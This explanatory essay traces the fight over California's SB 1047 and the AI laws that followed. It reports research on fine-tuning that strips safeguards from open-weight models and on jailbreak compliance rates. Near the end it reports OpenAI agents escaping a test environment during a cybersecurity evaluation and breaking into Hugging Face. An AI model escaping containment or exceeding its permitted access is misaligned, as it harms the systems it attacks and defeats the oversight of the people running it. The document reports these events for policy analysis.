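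Holding back open models in California would also have done little about models from elsewhere. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024) named three leading open models in June 2024. Two were Chinese, and it rated both as generally stronger than Meta's.

### Harm compared with what?

The marginal risk of releasing a model's weights is the danger that the release adds, which is small if a criminal could do the same damage with a search engine or another company's model. Another a16z article, *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, argued that until people reasonably understood AI's marginal risk, they should recognise its potential for good, and that the best policy might be to invest aggressively in AI.

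In a July 2024 report, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, advised against restricting open weights at that time because the evidence did not show that restrictions were needed. It did not rule out future restrictions, and it wanted the government to keep collecting evidence and be ready to act. The report supports Midha's opposition to immediate restrictions on open models. It gives less support to leaving developers alone, since the tests that SB 1047 required would have produced some of the evidence the agency said was missing.

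Midha had dismissed the safety concerns as "largely science fiction". In his letter to Lofgren, Wiener answered the same charge from other opponents by pointing out that OpenAI and Anthropic had both identified chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities as a potential threat from their models. These warnings show that leading developers took the danger seriously, though they do not measure how much danger a release would add. Wiener also said the bill was not about "Terminator" scenarios, although its list of critical harms included damage by a model acting with little human oversight.

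The bill included a version of the marginal-risk test. Its final text excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm to which the model had not materially contributed. The supporters' summary said the bill therefore "only includes marginal risks".

How much risk a release is judged to add depends heavily on the baseline. Mowshowitz imagined two companies, Acme and Zenith, which publish equally dangerous models. After an attack, Acme says the criminals would otherwise have used Zenith's model, and Zenith says they would have used Acme's. If both excuses work, neither company is responsible. A long series of releases can raise the same problem, because each adds only a little to the one before. The bill's final text partly avoided this problem by comparing a model's information with sources other than covered models and their derivatives, so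 Acme could not have pointed to Zenith's model if that was covered too. However, the baseline still included smaller models and anything that had already leaked from a large model onto the public internet.

### What later tests found

Some of the research on safeguards that survive fine-tuning came from the bill's supporters. Hendrycks co-authored *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa and colleagues, 2024), which found that a little fine-tuning removed existing safeguards. The paper presented a method meant to withstand hundreds of fine-tuning steps and called it a promising way to make open models safer, so Hendrycks evidently did not think the problem hopeless. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi and colleagues, 2024) then showed that modest changes to the attack could defeat such defences, and that tests easily make them look stronger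 than they are.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) reported better results with the approach Mowshowitz had dismissed. The researchers, some of them from EleutherAI, removed text related to biological threats before training models of 6.9 billion parameters. The models kept their unrelated abilities and resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, far more than earlier defences had withstood. This is evidence that a developer can make an open model safer in a lasting way. But the models were small, and they could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in a prompt or through a search tool. Filtering also seems less promising against cyberattacks, because much of the knowledge needed to attack software is also needed to write and defend it.

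Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as a well-resourced attacker might. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace and colleagues, 2025) reports that this model still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" danger level. The fine-tuned model might have been slightly more capable in biology than other open models.

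OpenAI's test was close to what SB 1047 would have required of a covered developer, and OpenAI went on to publish the weights. This counts against Midha's claim that the bill set an impossible standard, and against the fear that a duty to consider modified versions would end open releases. The test was easier to pass because the model was not especially dangerous. A developer whose model failed would have had no comparable way to publish safely. The result also covers only the attacks OpenAI could mount in 2025, and the weights will still be available when attackers have better methods.

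Not every developer takes such care. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that, under a common jailbreak, the most secure DeepSeek model it tested complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. Because DeepSeek publishes its weights, it could not have corrected the copies people had already downloaded.

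## Thresholds, the veto and the laws that followed

### Which developers the bill covered

Midha claimed that SB 1047 would hurt startups. He expected better algorithms and cheaper computing to push many models over the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations, not only those of the technology giants. Wiener answered that the bill did not apply to startups, because it covered only models that also cost more than $100 million to train. He defended the compute threshold as a clear way to exclude models that current evidence showed could not cause critical harm. Developers had already tested the models then on the market for highly hazardous capabilities, and none had used 10^26 operations.

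Better algorithms and cheaper computing, the two trends in Midha's forecast, would not widen the bill's reach as he expected. If algorithms improve, a developer can match today's 10^26-operation model with fewer operations, which puts the new model below the threshold. Cheaper computing lets more companies reach 10^26 operations, but a model also had to meet the $100 million cost condition. If the price of computing halved, $100 million would buy 2 × 10^26 operations, and the bill would apply only to models at least that large. Timothy B. Lee had the opposite worry, that the cost condition could leave the law toothless.

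In its August letter, a16z called the $100 million condition "largely meaningless" because many AI startups, including several it had funded, had raised well over that amount to pay for training. But the condition applied to spending on computing for one model, so a company could raise $300 million, spend it on staff and several smaller models, and never come under the bill. Still, Wiener's statement that startups were exempt was too strong, since a few young companies planned to spend $100 million on a single model.

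The letter also said that at least three existing models exceeded the bill's fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, and predicted that the number of covered models would at least triple within a year. This was a mistake, because that threshold applied only to further training of a model the bill already covered. The three models were Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1 405B and probably GPT-4. The bill covered none of them, because they were original models below its threshold of 10^26 operations.

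The Macintosh G4 comparison in Midha's Q&A, which Midha called "a great historical example", is wrong by a much larger margin. It rests on confusing a computer's speed with the total number of operations used in training, and the Q&A wrongly describes the threshold as operations "per second". A G4 could do roughly a billion operations a second, so it would take about three billion years to do 10^26.

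a16z's letter had a better version of the argument. American export controls in the 1990s restricted computers by speed, and today's smartphones exceed those limits. That is a fair warning about writing technical figures into law. But even an iPhone 14, at the 15.8 trillion operations a second the letter gives, would need about 200,000 years to train a covered model.

### Compute as a measure in 2026

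By December 2026 there was good evidence on Midha's other complaint, that training compute reveals little about what a model can do. On 4 December Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10^26 operations. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reported the disclosure. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that the figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first. A commenter there pointed out that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

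This supports Midha's doubt about compute as a measure, but not his forecast that the threshold would catch ever more small developers. SB 1047 would instead have missed most of the year's models from one of the leading laboratories.

California could not have fixed this easily, either. Mowshowitz's guide to the final text explains that a state agency could have changed the compute figures from January 2027, but not the dollar amounts. Mowshowitz was very confident that 10^26 operations would cost less than $100 million by then. The agency could therefore have lowered the compute threshold to 10^25 without covering any more models, since any model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations would have cost too little to qualify. This was reassuring for small developers, as Mowshowitz intended, but it also meant that the Legislature would have had to vote again to keep the law up to date with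 the technology.

Finding a better measure is difficult. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. One is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve science problems and write code, so two models with the same loss may differ greatly in ability.

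### The August amendments

The Assembly Appropriations Committee changed the bill again in August 2024, and Anthropic had suggested many of the changes. Most of them answered something a16z had complained about. According to Mowshowitz's guide, the committee:

- removed the penalty of perjury, which ended any basis for the talk of jail
- replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", which met much of the complaint about vagueness
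- abolished the Frontier Model Division, whose power to redefine covered models a16z had called unchecked, and gave some of its work to a nine-member board with a seat for the open-source community
- set the $10 million floor for fine-tuning, which closed the gap a16z had found
- limited the large civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat
- exempted the safety protocols that developers gave the attorney general from public records requests, which a16z had feared competitors would use

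The limit on penalties brought the bill closer to Wiener's inaccurate July description of it. Mowshowitz found the limit "rather scary" in a law about catastrophes, because the state could no longer impose a serious fine until the damage had happened or was imminent. The attorney general could still ask a court to order a developer to fix a violation. Mowshowitz still supported the amended bill, calling it "by far the best light-touch bill we are ever going to get".

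a16z did not come round. The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August by about three votes to one, and minutes later Martin Casado appeared on the podcast episode Aarthi and Sriram's *SB 1047 passes the CA house*. The hosts introduced him as one of the people who had led the charge against it. (One of them, Sriram Krishnan, was also a partner at a16z, and told listeners that he thought the bill harmful to startups.) The amendments had dealt with the firm's narrower objections, but they could not meet Midha's demand for zero liability at the model layer.

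### The veto

The state Senate accepted the amendments the next day, and the bill went to Newsom. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, recalls that eight of California's members of Congress had already taken the unusual step of intervening against a state bill.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, which Mowshowitz reprinted in full, he objected that the bill applied only to the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous", and that the bill might give the public a false sense of security. He also complained that it would apply strict standards to the most basic functions of a large system, regardless of where people used the system and whether it handled sensitive data or made critical decisions.

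In his veto message, Newsom shared Midha's doubts about compute and his preference for rules about use. But he treated the concerns as real rather than as science fiction. He rejected the idea that there was no problem to solve, wrote that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and said that safety protocols "must be adopted".

Wiener called the veto a setback for the oversight of large companies. He complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and rejected any suggestion that it lacked a basis in evidence. Mowshowitz did not believe Newsom's stated objection that the bill exempted small developers, since Newsom had warned weeks earlier that it might have a "chilling effect". He thought Newsom would have been more likely to veto a bill with a lower threshold, and suggested that the real reason was worry about the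 industry, lobbying, or Newsom's presidential ambitions.

Mowshowitz is probably right that Newsom would not have signed a broader bill, though this is a guess about his motives. Newsom's objection itself has proved stronger than Mowshowitz expected, because a rule based on size and cost would have missed many of the strongest models of 2026. But those were general models from a leading laboratory that had learned to train them efficiently, not the small, specialised models Newsom had in mind.

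### What California kept

Newsom asked three academics to help develop an alternative: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former state supreme court justice. Wiener then wrote a narrower bill, SB 53. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and that it took effect on 1 January 2026.

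SB 53 kept the part of SB 1047 that Mowshowitz had considered central, the requirement that the largest developers write, publish and follow a safety framework. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and the law protects employees who raise concerns. SB 53 dropped the duty to take reasonable care against catastrophe, the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, the shutdown requirement and the outside audits. The maximum fine is $1 million, a tenth of what SB 1047 allowed for a first violation involving a model at the cost threshold.

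The law also replaced the $100 million training cost with a test of the company's size. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations, but the main duties fall only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. This is a better answer to Midha than Wiener gave in 2024, because nobody has to decide whether researchers' salaries or failed training runs count towards the cost of a model, and cheaper computing cannot bring a company with low revenue under those duties. The disadvantage is that a small company with a very dangerous model is exempt from most of the law.

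SB 53 neither exempts open-weight models nor sets special rules for them. Under the law, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available for others to use, copy or modify, so publishing weights counts. A covered company that publishes weights must disclose the same things as one that sells access. But SB 53 does not require the company to shut down anyone's copy or make it liable for what a model fine-tuned by someone else does. People who suffer harm can still sue under ordinary tort law, as they could before. The fear that SB 1047 would stop open releases therefore applies little to SB 53, as does the hope that it would stop dangerous ones.

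### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That September, San Francisco Public Press compared it with SB 53 and found that late amendments had removed powerful provisions on liability and transparency from both. The New York bill kept stiffer fines and covered some models derived from larger ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law.

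The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to a November 2026 summary by The Paypers, a trade publication, it requires large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. SB 1047 would have set the same deadline, which is much shorter than the one California later enacted. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation.

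*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. SB 1047 would have required these audits from 2026, but the other two states left them out of their laws.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as oversight through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. All three apply to developers based on their size, not on whether they publish weights. The states therefore adopted SB 1047's paperwork requirements, which a16z had called burdensome for startups, but applied them to companies that can easily afford them.

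### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wiener had wanted a law for this kind of event, but California told Pho's outlet that it did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, explains that companies must report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law expressly excludes safety evaluations like OpenAI's.

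Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. Its definition of a safety incident partly supports him. The bill required a report, even if nobody had been hurt, when a model acted on its own in a way no user had requested, or when important controls failed, if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

But the bill applied only to covered models. IT之家 reported that McCandlish blamed the compute threshold for leaving the incident outside regulation. If McCandlish is right, SB 1047 would not have covered it either, because the bill used the same threshold and added a cost condition. Wiener's claim depends on how much compute went into OpenAI's models, and laboratories usually keep that secret.

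Wiener also told Mission Local that critics had called the risks science fiction, and that "we were right, and the critics were wrong". That is a fair reply to Midha's general dismissal of safety concerns, but a less fair one to his specific prediction that models were unlikely to go rogue and produce weapons of mass destruction. Breaking into a company's computers is a much smaller harm than the ones SB 1047 listed, but it shows that a model can start an attack without a malicious user. Midha's proposal to punish malicious users would not address such an attack.

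OpenAI's leaders, who had opposed SB 1047, responded by calling for a stronger SB 53. Wiener and two other state legislators, Alex Bores of New York, who wrote the RAISE Act, and Daniel Didech of Illinois, urged laboratories to negotiate limits on the pace of development and let third parties verify them. According to a California Senate press release, they presented this in their letter as a step companies could take immediately while governments caught up.

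### The fight moves to Washington

In December 2024, Casado told a Fortune conference that he was "cautiously optimistic" about AI policy under the incoming Trump administration (Fortune, 2024). In August 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a network of political committees with more than $100 million to spend against strict AI regulation. The network chose Bores, who was running for Congress, as its first target. In October 2025, Wiener entered the race for the San Francisco congressional seat held by Nancy Pelosi.

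The industry also wanted Congress to stop states from regulating AI. The US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in July 2025. President Trump tried to discourage such laws by executive order that December. Wiener called the order outrageous and said in February 2026 that SB 53 would make a good national standard.

In December 2026, Congress was considering three major proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer that month, reports that each would create a federal regulator and let the government block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws. The proposals go well beyond SB 53, and in some respects beyond SB 1047. For example, the MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Wiener had denied in 2024 that he was proposing this kind of licensing.

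Anthropic circulated its own draft. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The draft would treat models as frontier systems if they were trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in SB 1047. McCandlish acknowledged that this might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently.

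David Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump, responded much as Midha had in 2024. He wrote that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). In late November he added that the costs could give better-funded laboratories an edge. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he put leading models at about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed cutoff. Anthropic's disclosure four days later showed that his estimate was far too high for most of its own leading models.

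The objection is stronger against this threshold than it was against SB 1047's. At mid-2024 prices, 10^25 operations cost about $10 million, and the price has since fallen, so a compute test alone would soon cover ordinary startups. A revenue test like California's would exempt them. McCandlish described the lower figure as a threshold for large developers' models, which suggests that Anthropic wants such a test. Sacks assumes in his warning that the bill's limits on company size would not hold.
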